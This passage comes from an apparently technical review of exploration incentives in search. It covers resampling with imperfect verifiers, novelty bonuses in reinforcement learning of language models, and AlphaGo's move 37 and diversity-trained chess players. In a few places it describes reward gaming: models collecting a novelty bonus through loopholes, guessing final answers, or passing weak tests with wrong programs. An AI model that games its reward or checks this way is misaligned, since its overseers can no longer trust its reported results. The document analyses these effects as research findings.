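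To see what would reduce the number of attempts needed, suppose the proposal is a chain of choices and the generator gets each one right 10% of the time. Four choices give $p = 0.0001$ and twelve give $p = 10^{-12}$. The table shows roughly how many attempts give a 95% chance of success.

| Method | Four choices | Twelve choices |
|---|---:|---:|
| Plain repetition | 30,000 | 3 trillion |
| Bonus that makes the good proposal 100 times as likely | 300 | 30 billion |
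| Better generator that gets each choice right 50% of the time | 47 | 12,000 |
| Reliable check halfway through the chain | 470 | 4.7 million |

The figure for the bonus is generous because the earlier example, where 1% of outputs were unusual and all got the same bonus, had a maximum factor of 100. If the good proposal looks ordinary, the bonus makes it harder to find. The better generator gains much more on the long chain because the improvement compounds with each choice.

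The halfway check helps by adding retention to variation and testing, so the search can keep a correct first half and vary only the rest. It then needs two one-in-a-million events in sequence instead of a single one-in-a-trillion event. For the four-choice proposal, plain repetition takes few resources if each test does, and a novelty reward would be an unnecessary complication. For the twelve-choice proposal, repetition alone would take too many attempts for most purposes.

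These figures assume that $p$ is known and the same throughout, but people often have only an average over many problems. Suppose the average is 0.0001 because the generator has a 1% chance per attempt on one problem in 100 and no chance on the rest. Then 30,000 attempts at each problem will almost certainly solve that one and none of the others. Bay and Yearick (2026), in *When More Sampling Hurts*, prove that putting an average success rate into the formula gives only an upper limit whenever the rates vary.

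For the same average success rate, repeated attempts can solve far fewer problems when some are much harder than others. In *Sample, Mix, or Verify?* (Iyengar, 2026), a small language model had an average success rate of 27% on 128 mathematics problems. If every problem were equally hard, ten attempts each would solve 96% of them. The measured rates for individual problems give 61%, because the model almost never solved 44 of the problems. *How Do Large Language Monkeys Get Their Power (Laws)?* (2025) shows that when many problems have success rates close to zero, the gains from repetition follow a slow power law. If the share of unsolved problems falls in proportion to $n^{-1/4}$, where $n$ is the number of attempts per problem, halving that share takes 16 times as many attempts.

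### When the test makes mistakes

The calculation so far also assumes a perfect test. Iyengar derives an exact formula for a system that makes $N$ independent attempts and submits a random one of those the test accepts. Let $\tau$ be the chance that the test accepts a good proposal and $f$ the chance that it accepts a bad one. Each attempt then yields an accepted good proposal with probability $a = \tau p$, and an accepted proposal of either kind with probability $s = \tau p + f(1-p)$. The chance that the system submits a good proposal is

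$$\frac{a}{s}\left(1 - (1-s)^N\right).$$

As $N$ grows, the part in large brackets approaches 1, so the chance of success can never exceed $a/s$. Suppose that $p = 0.0001$ and the test accepts every good proposal and one in 1,000 bad ones. In 30,000 attempts it will accept about 3 good proposals and 30 bad ones, so the ceiling is about 9%. The chance of success is already 8.8% after 3,000 attempts, and the other 27,000 add almost nothing. A ceiling of 95% would require a test that accepts no more than one in 190,000 bad proposals. For $p = 10^{-12}$, the limit is one in 19 trillion. The test has to be better when good proposals are rarer, which is a serious problem for anyone hoping to find very unconventional ideas by brute force.

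Stroebl, Kapoor and Narayanan (2024), in *The Limits of Inference Scaling Through Resampling*, make the same point by contrasting proof checkers, which reject wrong proofs, with software tests, which miss some bugs. They repeatedly sampled programs until one passed a basic set of tests, then ran a more thorough set. Programs from weaker models failed the thorough tests more often, and some of these models could not have matched a single attempt by GPT-4o even with unlimited sampling. When the researchers also penalized each faulty program that passed the basic tests, the best number of attempts was often below ten.

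A better generator still needs a better test. Iyengar compared 17 models and found that the basic tests passed 1.5% of the wrong programs from the weakest model and 31% of those from GPT-4o. Stronger models write fewer wrong programs, but those are harder to catch. *Examining False Positives under Inference Scaling for Mathematical Reasoning* (2025) likewise found that the gap between automatic and manual marking of mathematics persisted however many solutions the model wrote.

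In principle, a second test solves much of the problem if its mistakes are independent of the first test's. If it also accepted one bad proposal in 1,000, the ceiling in the example would rise from 9% to 99%. But tests often make the same mistakes. Iyengar found that, on one set of mathematics problems, a third of the wrong answers were accepted by at least six of eight language models acting as judges. Asking for nine verdicts instead of one made almost no difference on those problems, though it improved results by up to 4.8 percentage points on a set of science questions.

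Wrongly rejecting good proposals is usually less harmful, because the system can try again. Trying again doesn't help when the test rejects a whole category of proposals, as the firm's scorer might do with folded shells.

Without a test, many systems take a vote among the model's attempts and choose the most common answer. In Iyengar's data, at least one attempt was correct on 98% of the mathematics problems, but the vote returned the correct answer on only about 43%. Bay and Yearick explain that more samples only make the vote more certain to pick the model's most probable answer. A correct proposal that the model is unlikely to produce therefore loses the vote.

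### Whether the objective can recognise a halfway step

The halfway check in the table works only if a test can show that the first half is right. Sutton and the advocates of novelty rewards agree that a search needs variation and has to keep promising candidates. They disagree most about whether the objective can identify those candidates. Stanley and Lehman think that for ambitious goals it usually can't, as with the vacuum tube and the computer.

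Reinforcement learning has a good answer to this when the same kind of task comes up many times. A halfway step doesn't have to resemble the goal if the system can learn from experience what the step tends to lead to. Temporal-difference learning, which Sutton developed in the 1980s, does this by adjusting the estimated value of a situation $s$ towards that of the situation $s'$ that follows it. In a game with no reward until the end, the rule is

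$$V(s) \leftarrow V(s) + \alpha\,[V(s') - V(s)],$$

where $V$ is the estimated chance of winning and $\alpha$ sets how far each result changes it. If a strange position has a value of 0.2, the next one has a value of 0.6 and $\alpha$ is 0.5, the strange position's value rises to 0.4. Over many games, positions that look bad but lead to wins get high values, so the objective of winning comes to recognise them.

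Learning the value of an intermediate step takes repeated experience, which a board game provides in abundance. Nobody could have repeated the invention of the computer a million times to learn how useful vacuum tubes were. Sutton wants systems to gather more experience of their own. In Sequoia Capital's *Rich Sutton and Khurram Javed*, a 2026 podcast, he puts language models at roughly a quarter of intelligence and describes plans for agents that learn continuously from what they do. Such agents could learn to value more kinds of intermediate step, but probably not a step unlike anything they have experienced.

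*What's a Science Startup Doing with an Open-Endedness Team?* (2026), Lila Sciences' profile of a group led by Stanley, describes Thomas Sheppard's internship at a company that used machine learning to optimise its recipes for synthetic diamonds. The company normally threw out batches that looked sub-par, but one was so odd that Sheppard kept analysing it. Selecting batches only for crystal quality would have meant discarding it. One story from a company's own profile can't show how often such batches are worth keeping, and analysing every failure would be expensive.

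The twelve-choice example gives a rough idea of when that extra search is worthwhile. Suppose the objective can't detect a correct first half, but a novelty rule keeps 1,000 unusual candidates and one of them has it. The search must divide its attempts among all 1,000, so finding the second half takes about 3 billion attempts instead of 3 million. Starting from nothing each time would take a thousand times as many, about 3 trillion. But if the rule had to keep a million candidates to be sure of including the right one, the search would also need about 3 trillion attempts, and the rule would save nothing.

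## Whether novelty bonuses widen what language models can solve

Since 2025, several research groups have trained language models with and without a novelty bonus to see whether it lets them solve more problems. Most of these experiments use mathematics problems, because a program can check the final answers. The bonus has worked better than the sceptics would expect, but most of the experiments use only problems that the model could already solve occasionally.

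### How success on some problems narrows the answers to others

Yue and colleagues compared models before and after reinforcement learning, while Song and colleagues studied models during training. Song and colleagues trained Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct and Qwen-2.5-7B-Base with GRPO on mathematics questions, recorded every answer the models sampled, and drew the same number of answers from the base models. The models in training solved new questions faster at first, but they later slowed down and solved fewer of the training questions in total than the base models did.

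This is odd, because under GRPO a model learns nothing from a question when every sampled answer is wrong. If training on one question did not affect the others, a model in training would keep answering an unsolved question as the base model does, and would solve it just as soon. But Song and colleagues found that the trained models also gave fewer different answers to the questions they had not solved. They conclude that the narrowing spreads from solved questions to unsolved ones. For example, a model that learns to start every problem by setting up an equation may stop drawing diagrams, even on a problem that needs one.

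A bonus could therefore help a model solve more problems just by preserving the variety it started with, even if the model learns nothing new.

### A bonus for rare answers

Song and colleagues adapted the UCB1 bonus to final answers. If training has sampled the answer $a$ to question $x$ a total of $N(x,a)$ times, the bonus is

$$b(x,a) = \min\left\{1, \sqrt{\frac{1}{N(x,a)}}\right\},$$

which is 1 the first time, 0.5 the fourth time and 0.1 the hundredth time. Counting works here because the base models gave fewer than 50 different final answers per question on average. Counting complete solutions would be pointless, since almost every one has different wording. The drawback is that two solutions that reach the same number by different methods count as the same.

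In this plain form, the bonus helped the models solve more of the training questions but did not reliably improve their results on test questions. Song and colleagues suspect this is because the bonus keeps rewarding answers already known to be wrong. The bonus is still 0.71 the second time a model gives a wrong answer and 0.58 the third time. Rewarding repeated mistakes may reinforce behavior that hurts the model's results on other questions.

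Song and colleagues fixed this by subtracting a baseline from the bonus, so that it can become a penalty. The version that usually worked best subtracts a constant. With a constant of 0.5, an answer earns a reward the first three times it appears and a penalty from the fifth time on. They also switched the bonus off whenever every answer in a group was correct, because the penalty would otherwise have pushed the model away from right answers. The results don't show how much each of these two changes contributed. On the easier training questions, they set the constant to 1, the highest value the bonus can take, so the adjusted bonus only penalised repetition.

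They also tried a method that ignores history and penalises an answer each time it recurs among the answers sampled together. The table shows pass@32 on test questions, averaged over three runs, for models trained on the harder of the two main question sets.

| Training | Llama, best point | Llama, end | Qwen, best point | Qwen, end |
|---|---:|---:|---:|---:|
| No bonus | 47.4% | 36.2% | 62.7% | 58.0% |
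| Plain bonus | 47.3% | 38.8% | 62.7% | 58.0% |
| Bonus minus a constant | 44.8% | 39.3% | 64.2% | 58.9% |
| Penalty for repeats in a group | 46.9% | 41.0% | 63.1% | 59.4% |

At the best point in training, the bonuses made little difference to pass@32, and the constant baseline lowered Llama's result. By the end, most of the bonuses gave a higher pass@32 than no bonus did. Without a bonus, Llama fell about 11 points from its peak, compared with about 6 with the penalty for repeats, so the main effect for Llama was a slower decline. Accuracy on single attempts (pass@1) improved more clearly. The constant baseline raised the best score from 21.8% to 24.3% for Llama and from 40.3% to 41.9% for Qwen.

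The two kinds of bonus also have different loopholes. A model can collect the historical bonus by giving the same rare answer eight times in a row, which leaves the finished model with little variety. It can avoid the penalty for repeats by cycling through the same eight wrong answers without ever finding a new one. In practice, models found more answers during training with the historical bonus, while the penalty for repeats usually left the final model's answers more varied.

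Song and colleagues also proved that counting answers can help if what a learner finds out about one way of reasoning carries over to all the others that reach the same answer. When $K$ ways of reasoning lead to only $m$ different answers, regret after $T$ rounds then grows no faster than $\sqrt{mT\log T}$, which depends on $m$ rather than the much larger $K$. Without this generalisation, a learner may still have to try a number of ways proportional to $K$. Language models probably generalise like this to some extent, but that is also why the loss of variety can spread.

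### Novelty in a model's own representations

*Representation-Based Exploration for Language Models* compares whole solutions instead of final answers. It uses hidden states, the lists of numbers that a model computes internally as it processes text, and averages them over a solution to get a single vector $h$. If $h_1, \dots, h_{i-1}$ are the vectors of earlier solutions, the bonus for a new one is

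$$h^\top \Sigma^{-1} h, \qquad \Sigma = \lambda I + \sum_{j<i} h_j h_j^\top,$$

where $I$ is the identity matrix and $\lambda$ is a small positive constant that keeps the calculation stable. Researchers call this an elliptical bonus. It plays the role of a count in spaces where nothing occurs exactly twice.

For example, suppose the vectors have only two components, $\lambda$ is 1, and nine earlier solutions all had the vector $(1, 0)$. Then $\Sigma$ has 10 and 1 on its diagonal. A tenth solution with the vector $(1, 0)$ gets a bonus of 0.1, while one with the vector $(0, 1)$ gets a bonus of 1.

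The researchers first tested the bonus without any training. A model wrote a large pool of solutions, and the method repeatedly picked the one least like those already picked, sending only these picks to the verifier. With Qwen-2.5-14B-Instruct, this made verification more than 50% more efficient than random picking on almost every task. Strong models and hard questions benefited most, while the weakest models gained nothing or did worse. The advantage also disappeared when the researchers made the sampling much more random, probably because incoherent text looks novel too. Novelty search had the same problem in the maze without outer walls.

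Selecting from a pool suits cases like the footbridge firm's, where tests are expensive. In a trial with protein sequences, picking at random took about 240 tests on average to find a plausible protein, and picking by novelty took about 7. The tests were predictions by another program, so the saving in a laboratory could be much smaller. Selection also can't find anything the generator hasn't put in the pool.

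A variant used the bonus to influence each word fragment as the model wrote. On the 200 hardest solvable problems in one test set, it solved fewer problems than ordinary sampling when given few attempts, and more only after about 500 to 650 attempts per problem.

During training, the researchers added the bonus to the reward for every answer, right or wrong, and measured each answer's novelty against the others in its group. Qwen-2.5-7B-Instruct trained this way needed 80 attempts per problem on a 2024 mathematics competition to match what ordinary GRPO training achieved with 256. The bonus also kept pass rates at large $k$ from falling below the base model's, as Yue and colleagues had found they did. A simpler method, which gives larger rewards for answers the model is unlikely to produce, did slightly better than the bonus on the competition problems with fewer than 64 attempts and worse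 with more.

### A separate model for exploring

A correctness reward covers only a small part of what a language model knows. Punjwani and Goldblum (2026), in *Decoupling Exploration from Optimization in RLVR*, point out that a model could forget most of Wikipedia and still earn full reward on mathematics problems. If a novelty bonus pushes the model into strange behaviour that damages its other abilities, the correctness reward will not reveal or repair the damage. They therefore train two initially identical models, an explorer that receives the bonus and a student that learns only from the explorer's best answers.

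The explorer's reward for an answer $\tau$ is

$$r(\tau) = r_{\text{correct}}(\tau) + \lambda \, r_{\text{novelty}}(\tau)\, \mathbf{1}[\tau \text{ is correct}] + r_{\text{overlong}}(\tau).$$

Here $r_{\text{correct}}$ is 1 for a correct answer and −1 for a wrong one, $r_{\text{overlong}}$ is a penalty for very long answers, and $\lambda$ is the weight of the bonus. The indicator $\mathbf{1}$ is 1 if the answer is correct and 0 otherwise, so a wrong answer gets no bonus, however unusual it is. When Punjwani and Goldblum gave the bonus to all answers, training became unstable because the explorer could get it by writing novel nonsense. The novelty score comes from random network distillation, applied to the model's hidden states instead of game screens.

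A filter then removes any of the explorer's answers that are incorrect, exceed a length limit or contain repetition loops. It keeps only the shortest remaining answer to each problem, up to 500 answers in total. The student learns to imitate these answers and then trains with ordinary reinforcement learning, without a bonus. The process can repeat, with each round starting from the previous round's student, and several explorers can work in parallel.

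Punjwani and Goldblum tested the method on Qwen3-1.7B, Qwen3-4B and Ministral-3-3B-Instruct, with seven sets of math problems. Two sets were too easy to separate the methods well, so the table averages the other five: three years of the AIME competition, MATH500 and Minerva-Math. Each pair of figures gives pass@1 and pass@64. DAPO is a refinement of GRPO.

| Training | Qwen3-1.7B | Qwen3-4B | Ministral-3-3B |
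|---|---:|---:|---:|
| None (starting model) | 43.4% / 73.8% | 61.1% / 79.9% | 28.0% / 56.5% |
| DAPO | 45.6% / 74.6% | 62.6% / 81.1% | 29.6% / 60.1% |
| DAPO with four times the steps | 47.3% / 76.2% | 63.6% / 82.8% | 30.9% / 62.4% |
| DAPO with the bonus added directly | 45.1% / 74.4% | 62.2% / 80.8% | 29.2% / 59.2% |
| Explorer and student, one round | 48.9% / 77.8% | 64.7% / 84.5% | 32.2% / 64.6% |
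| Explorers and student, several rounds | 51.8% / 83.0% | 66.5% / 87.6% | 34.8% / 72.6% |

Adding the bonus directly made the models' answers more varied but lowered pass@1 by about half a point compared with DAPO. It also made the models score lower than the starting model on tests of general knowledge, logic and following instructions. The drops were modest, but Punjwani and Goldblum suspect they would grow in longer training runs. Using a separate student avoided these drops. One round with an explorer and a student also beat DAPO on all three models, even when DAPO ran for four times as many steps, so the gain doesn't come from extra reinforcement learning.

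It is less clear how much of the gain comes from the bonus. On one competition set, Qwen3-1.7B reached 52.8% with the full method and 50.1% with DAPO. It reached only 49.8% without the filter, and the same when the student skipped its own reinforcement learning, so the method needed both steps to beat DAPO. Changing the novelty measure mattered less. Random network distillation averaged 48.9% over the five sets, compared with 48.1% for an elliptical bonus and 47.4% for a nearest-neighbour measure. Setting $\lambda$ to zero and leaving everything else unchanged would be the most direct test of what imitating short, correct answers achieves by itself, but the explorer weights that Punjwani and Goldblum list run from 0.25 to 2. Adding rounds also improved pass@1 more than adding explorers did, and each round adds imitation as well as exploration.

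Their results also show that more variety isn't always better. With $\lambda$ at 0.5, the smaller Qwen explorer gave an average of 12.6 different final answers to each competition problem, and its student gave 9.9. With $\lambda$ at 2, the explorer gave 23.6 but the student gave only 7.9, fewer than the starting model's 8.9. Each problem has just one correct answer, so nearly all of the different answers are wrong. The useful variety is in the ways of reaching the correct answer, which a count of final answers doesn't measure.

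### Bonuses that require a success

Hu, Jia and colleagues (2026), in *ExTra*, also pay for novelty only when an answer is correct, but they train a single model. Their method converts each solution $y$ into a vector $z$ that represents its meaning, and compares it with the vectors $z'$ of earlier solutions to the same problem. The bonus is

$$r_{\text{int}}(y) = \mathbf{1}[y \text{ is correct}]\left(1 - \max_{z'} \cos(z, z')\right),$$

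where the cosine is close to 1 for solutions with similar meanings. A correct solution with a similarity of 0.95 to its closest predecessor earns 0.05, while one with a similarity of 0.60 earns 0.40.

The novelty bonus is added after GRPO has rescaled the rewards within a group. Adding it earlier would distort the rewards. For instance, if every answer in a group is correct, the rewards would differ only by their bonuses, and dividing by the tiny standard deviation would turn trivial differences in wording into strong signals. Adding the bonus afterwards keeps such differences small, and the model can still learn from problems it always gets right.

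On six sets of mathematics problems, this bonus alone raised Qwen3-1.7B's average pass@1 from 47.1% with GRPO to 51.1%, and its pass@16 from 66.4% to 70.6%. So a bonus applied directly to the trained model can improve its mathematics, contrary to what Punjwani and Goldblum found with theirs. The two bonuses measure novelty differently and are added differently, and either difference could explain the disagreement. The six test sets don't measure damage to other abilities, which was Punjwani and Goldblum's main concern.

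Orney, Hamid and colleagues (2026), in *Poly-EPO*, want to give some credit to failures as well. They give the example of a programmer whose first attempts at a better algorithm fail the tests. The programmer should keep working on it instead of going back to a slow method that works. Their method scores a set of $n$ answers together:

$$f(x, y_1, \dots, y_n) = \left(\frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n} r(x, y_i)\right) d(x, y_1, \dots, y_n),$$

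where $r$ is the reward for each answer and $d$ measures how varied the strategies are, according to a language model that sorts the answers by approach.

The score multiplies the share of correct answers by $d$, the number of distinct strategies divided by the number of answers. Suppose two of four answers are correct. If all four use the same strategy, the score is $0.5 \times 0.25 = 0.125$. Replacing one wrong answer with another wrong answer that tries a new strategy doubles the score to 0.25, so the new strategy gets credit even though it failed. But if all four answers are wrong, the score is zero no matter how varied they are. Orney and colleagues report gains of up to 20% in pass@k on mathematics tests.

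The methods therefore differ in what they can do with a problem that the model always fails:

| Method | What counts as different | Reward signal when every answer is wrong |
|---|---|---|
| Song and colleagues | A final answer that is rare in training or in its group | Yes |
| *Representation-Based Exploration for Language Models* | Hidden states unlike those of the rest of the group | Yes |
| Punjwani and Goldblum | Hidden states unlike those seen in training | No |
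| Hu and colleagues | A meaning unlike that of earlier solutions | No |
| Orney and colleagues | A set of answers with several strategies | No |

Giving a novelty bonus only to correct answers keeps the model from learning to write nonsense, but it directly increases variety only among those answers. It could still help indirectly with problems the model never solves. Song and colleagues found that the loss of variety spreads from solved problems to unsolved ones, and greater variety may spread the same way.

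Hu and colleagues use a separate technique when none of the model's answers to a problem is correct. It collects the partial solutions, picks the one the model wrote with the lowest average uncertainty, and later starts new attempts from there. This resembles Go-Explore, which returned to a promising place before exploring further. But a low-uncertainty start is one the model readily produces, so the technique may favour conventional approaches. Used alone, it raised pass@1 by 0.9 points and lowered pass@16 by 1.2. It worked much better together with the novelty bonus, and the full method reached 52.0% on pass@1 and 73.2% on pass@16.

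### Problems the base model never solved

The studies so far measure average success over whole test sets, so most of the gain can come from problems the base model already solves occasionally. In Punjwani and Goldblum's results, the starting Qwen3-1.7B gained about 3 points when its attempts doubled from 32 to 64. If each further doubling added as much, it would match the trained student's 83.0% after about 500 attempts. The real number is probably higher, since such gains usually slow down, but the student may still be finding the same solutions sooner rather than new ones.

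Song and colleagues ran the most direct test of whether a bonus helps with problems out of the base model's reach. They trained only on 996 questions that Llama had failed to solve in 512 attempts each. Both bonus methods they tried solved more of these questions during training than GRPO did. Some successes would be expected without any learning, since a question with a 0.1% success rate has a 60% chance of going unsolved in 512 attempts, but that applies to GRPO as well. The comparison therefore suggests that the bonuses helped the model find correct answers it would otherwise have missed.

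Training on these questions didn't meaningfully improve test results with any method. One possible reason is that a model rewarded for new final answers tries plausible numbers until it reaches the right one without a valid solution. Song and colleagues tried to discourage this by leaving the final answer out of the update, but the reasoning before it can still lead to an untried number.

The puzzles on which Sun and colleagues used partial credit are stronger evidence that a model can learn to solve new problems, because programs are harder to get right by guessing. Qwen3-4B-Instruct had to write programs that accept coloured tapes containing a given sequence. Before training, it failed all 12,800 attempts at the 100 test puzzles, so its average success rate was almost certainly below 0.03%. Training raised that rate to 100% without a novelty bonus.

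Sun and colleagues also found that a suitable curriculum could replace partial credit. They trained the model on simple puzzles, then on one of two intermediate families of similar difficulty, and finally on the target puzzles. Training on the pattern-matching family led to near-complete success, while training on the family that required reading colours as binary numbers left performance low. When the model received partial credit on a harder family, the share of tests passed rose a little and then stalled, and it never wrote a fully correct program. Both the curriculum and partial credit helped only when they led the model towards the skill that the target puzzles required.

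The curriculum of Cai and colleagues needed a stronger teacher's worked solutions to only 20 problems in each of three rounds. The five base models had failed on 538 problems in total, counting each model separately and allowing 256 attempts per problem. After the curriculum, the models solved 226 of these, but the total unsolved fell only to 350 because they also failed on 38 problems they had solved before. Some changes in both directions are probably due to chance, but the net gain of 188 is large.

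In *Does RL Expand the Capability Boundary of LLM Agents?*, Zhai, Shao and colleagues (2026) included a novelty bonus in an experiment with agents. They trained Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct to answer questions by searching a small collection of paragraphs. The bonus added 0.1 to the reward if an attempt retrieved a combination of paragraphs that no other attempt in the batch had retrieved. The test had 100 questions that required two linked searches, such as finding a film's director and then the director's nationality. Each model had 64 attempts per question, with up to five searches in each.

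| Training | Questions solved | Newly solved | Lost |
|---|---:|---:|---:|
| None (base model) | 77 | | |
| Imitation of expert searches | 73 | 3 | 7 |
| Reinforcement learning | 81 | 5 | 1 |
| Reinforcement learning with the bonus | 78 | 4 | 3 |

Plain reinforcement learning seems to do better here than training with the bonus, but the comparison is unfair because a technical problem stopped the bonus run after 700 of its 1,000 steps. Zhai and colleagues treat that run's result as only indicative. The plain run had also solved just 78 questions at step 850, so its lead appeared in the last 150 steps. Even the gain from plain training is uncertain, because if gains and losses were equally likely, six changes would split five to one or more unevenly about 22% of the time.

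The bonus may also have had little to add. In 64 attempts at a question, the base model already tried 40 different sequences of searches on average, and plain training raised this to about 45. On the five questions that only the trained model solved, the base model usually found the first piece of information but didn't use it properly in the second search, a problem that more unusual searches wouldn't have fixed.

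In *What Does an LLM Learn from Reinforcement Learning?*, Du, Tang and colleagues (2026) provide the strongest recent evidence for the sceptics. They took 29 school-level mathematics problems that Qwen2.5-Math-1.5B got wrong before reinforcement learning and right afterwards. When they sampled 64 answers to each problem from the base model, it solved all 29 at least once, with an average success rate of 23.5% on a single attempt. The problems were new only in the sense that the base model had failed them once, when it always chose its most probable next word. They were also easy, so this result is weak evidence about hard problems that a model fails hundreds of times.

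In a related model, Du and colleagues traced much of the early improvement to formatting. They identified internal features that reinforcement learning had strengthened, such as those for paragraph breaks and mathematical symbols, and artificially strengthened them in the base model. The share of answers that were correct and in the required format rose from 5.0% to 19.2%, compared with 17.5% after actual training. The share of correct answers in any format changed much less. A further 2,000 steps of training raised that share from 30.0% to 40.8%, so longer training seems to have improved the reasoning as well. Du and colleagues used no novelty bonus, but in studies that do, part of a gain in pass@1 may also come from presenting answers in a form that the checker accepts.

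### Whether the strategies are new

Solving more problems is different from solving them in new ways. *Representation-Based Exploration for Language Models* offers one measure of the difference by calculating how probable each trained model's answers were under the base model. Ordinary GRPO training shifted the model towards answers that were more probable under the base model, while training with the bonus shifted it towards less probable ones. The bonus therefore made the answers out-of-distribution relative to the base model's outputs. But odd wording also lowers an answer's probability, so the shift could be partly or mostly stylistic.

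Punjwani and Goldblum come closer to measuring strategies. They counted the distinct approaches among each model's answers to competition problems, using a classifier trained to judge whether two solutions take the same approach. The starting model, Qwen3-1.7B, used 0.100 distinct approaches per answer. Ordinary training with DAPO lowered this slightly to 0.096, while several rounds of bonus training with explorers raised it by about 40%, to 0.143. The count doesn't compare approaches between models, so some or all of the extra ones may be approaches that the starting model uses rarely.

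In the same experiments, the bonus generally made the explorers' written reasoning less likely to support their answers, though the effect was mild by the last round. The filter checks only final answers, so an explorer can earn a bonus for an unusual but wrong argument that happens to end in the right number, and that argument would then reach the student. A proof checker would reject such arguments, so proofs are a better test of new strategies than competition problems with numerical answers.

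There is good evidence that methods using novelty bonuses can help models solve more problems within 16 to 256 attempts, and that they can prevent much of the narrowing that ordinary training causes. The evidence that the bonuses create new strategies is much weaker. The clearest case of a model learning a skill it had practically never shown is the tape puzzles, where the model learned through partial credit or a well-chosen curriculum. The advantage of these methods is that they reward progress towards the solution, while a novelty bonus rewards anything new, whether or not it helps. But they require knowing which intermediate steps lead to the solution, and often nobody knows that for an open problem.

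The tape puzzles would also be a good test of the novelty bonus. An experiment could add a bonus for novel failed programs to the all-or-nothing reward, while keeping the number of samples the same and giving no partial credit. This would show whether rewarding novelty alone can get a model to its first success.

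## Whether discoveries in games, programs and mathematics needed exploration incentives

People already knew the answers to the competition problems in those experiments. AI systems have also produced moves, programs and proofs that surprised experts, and these cases could show whether an exploration incentive matters when the result is new to a field. To find out, one has to know what generated each proposal, what scored it, and whether the system still finds it without the incentive. Researchers have rarely tested the famous cases with the incentive removed.

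### Move 37

In March 2016 Google DeepMind's program AlphaGo beat Lee Sedol, then one of the world's best Go players. Its 37th move in the second game placed a stone on the fifth line, where human players rarely play at that stage, and commentators at first thought it was a mistake. The technology site Envisioning repeats the commonly cited estimate that a human had about a one in 10,000 chance of choosing the move. The estimate came from AlphaGo's policy network, which learned partly from expert games. So the move was out-of-distribution relative to human play.

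AlphaGo didn't play straight from those probabilities. It ran many simulations, each of which followed a line of play, evaluated the position at the end and passed the result back up the line. Zahavy, Veeriah and colleagues (2023), in *Diversifying AI*, give the rule for choosing which move to simulate next in AlphaZero, AlphaGo's successor, and AlphaGo's rule had the same form. In position $s$, the program picks the move $a$ with the highest

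$$Q(s,a) + C\,P(s,a)\,\frac{\sqrt{N(s)}}{1 + N(s,a)}.$$

Here $Q(s,a)$ is the move's average result so far, from −1 for a loss to 1 for a win, and $P(s,a)$ is its prior probability from the policy network. $N(s)$ is the number of visits to the position, $N(s,a)$ is the number of those visits in which this move was chosen, and $C$ sets the size of the bonus.

The second term is an exploration bonus like UCB1's, except that it is proportional to the prior. The search therefore starts with the moves to which the policy network assigns the highest probability, instead of trying every move once.

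Suppose a conventional move has a prior close to 1 and a strange move has a prior of 0.0001. Both have a value of 0 so far, and $C$ is 5.

| Visits to the conventional move | Its bonus | Bonus of the unvisited strange move |
|---:|---:|---:|
| 100 | 0.50 | 0.005 |
| 2,500 | 0.10 | 0.025 |
| 10,000 | 0.05 | 0.05 |

The strange move gets its first simulation just after 10,000 visits. If the conventional move had a value of 0.05 instead of 0, the first simulation would come after about 26,000 visits.

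That first visit halves the strange move's bonus, so further visits depend on good results. If its simulations average 0.2, its score stays well above the conventional move's and every further simulation goes to it. These programs play the move with the most visits, so the strange move needs about 10,000 more simulations before it is chosen. A search that stopped after 15,000 would play the conventional move, even though it had rated the strange move higher.

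In this calculation, the bonus leads the search to try the move once, and the evaluation determines whether the search returns to it. This fits Yang and colleagues' explanation of move 37, that the reward did not prescribe how to play. If the evaluation had measured resemblance to expert games, the strange move would have scored badly on its first visit and probably received few others.

Without the bonus, a search that gives untried moves a value of 0 would not try the strange move while any tried move had a value above 0. The bonus therefore looks important, but no known experiment has rerun the position without it by setting $C$ to zero. The search also never had to invent the move, which is the difficulty sceptics emphasise, because the rules of Go determine every legal move and the network gives each one some probability.

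### A chess team rewarded for differing

Zahavy and colleagues tested an explicit reward for being different. They studied chess puzzles that people can solve but strong programs can't, many of them composed to fool computers. Even with a million simulations per position, a quickly trained AlphaZero solved only 11.76% of one small set of these puzzles and 3.64% of another, inspired by a position by the physicist Roger Penrose.

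They trained a team of players that share one neural network, with an extra input telling the network which player it is. Player $i$ receives

$$r = (1-\lambda)\,r_d^i + \lambda\,r_e,$$

where $r_e$ is the result of the game and $r_d^i$ is the reward for differing. To calculate the latter, the system records where each player's pieces stand on average, as a list of numbers $\psi^i$, and finds the teammate $j$ whose list is closest. With $d$ as the distance between the two lists and $\phi(s,a)$ as the board after the move,

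$$r_d^i(s,a) = \left(1 - \left(\frac{d}{\ell_0}\right)^3\right)\phi(s,a)\cdot(\psi^i - \psi^j).$$

The last part is high when the board looks more like player $i$'s games than like its teammate's. The bracket sets the weight of that part. It is 0.875 when the players are half the target distance $\ell_0$ apart, zero at the target distance, and negative beyond it, which rewards the players for becoming more alike. The reward for differing therefore stops once the players differ enough, so they can concentrate on winning. Novelty search has no such limit. One member of the team, player 0, is rewarded only for the result of the game.

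The next table gives the gains over player 0 for a team of ten, with 100 million simulations per position. In the middle column, a rule based on the players' search statistics chose one player's answer. In the last column, a puzzle counts as solved if any player solved it.

| Puzzle set | Chosen player's answer | Any player correct |
|---|---:|---:|
| STS (about 1,000 puzzles) | +0.39% | +2.63% |
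| Challenge (15) | 0% | +11.1% |
| Penrose (53) | −0.61% | +4.41% |
| Hard Talkchess (200) | +9.16% | +15.79% |
| Lichess (about 500) | +1.67% | +2.52% |

The team clearly found more solutions than its strongest member. But on three of the five sets, the chosen answers were little or no better than player 0's, because the selection rule often passed over a player who had the solution. Variety helps much less when the evaluation used to choose a move has the same blind spots that made the puzzle hard.

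In matches from 74 unbalanced openings, player 0 was about 30 Elo points stronger than ordinary AlphaZero, although it never received the diversity reward. Zahavy and colleagues think it benefited from varied opponents and training games. Picking a suitable player for each opening raised the advantage to about 50 points, but that choice relied on hundreds of other games from the same opening, and a one-off discovery doesn't offer such repeated experience.

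A team of different players solved more puzzles than player 0 did with the same number of fresh searches, so extra attempts alone don't explain the gain. Switching off the diversity reward during play, after the players had trained with it, also reduced the gain. But three ordinary AlphaZeros, trained separately and without a diversity reward, also solved more puzzles together than one of them did alone. Three diverse teams did considerably better still, partly because they had 15 players between them, though training a whole diverse team takes no more compute than training a single AlphaZero.

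AlphaZero improved much more when Zahavy and colleagues let it start its training games from the puzzle positions, without the solutions. Its success rate rose from 11.76% to 76.47% on one set of puzzles and from 3.64% to 96.23% on another. It had failed mainly because it never reached such positions when playing against itself. Practice on one Penrose position helped little with another of a different type, where the success rate was 11.76%. Adding intermediate positions and more random move choices raised the success rate on the first set to 94.11%, so exploration did matter once the program had trained on the right kind of position.

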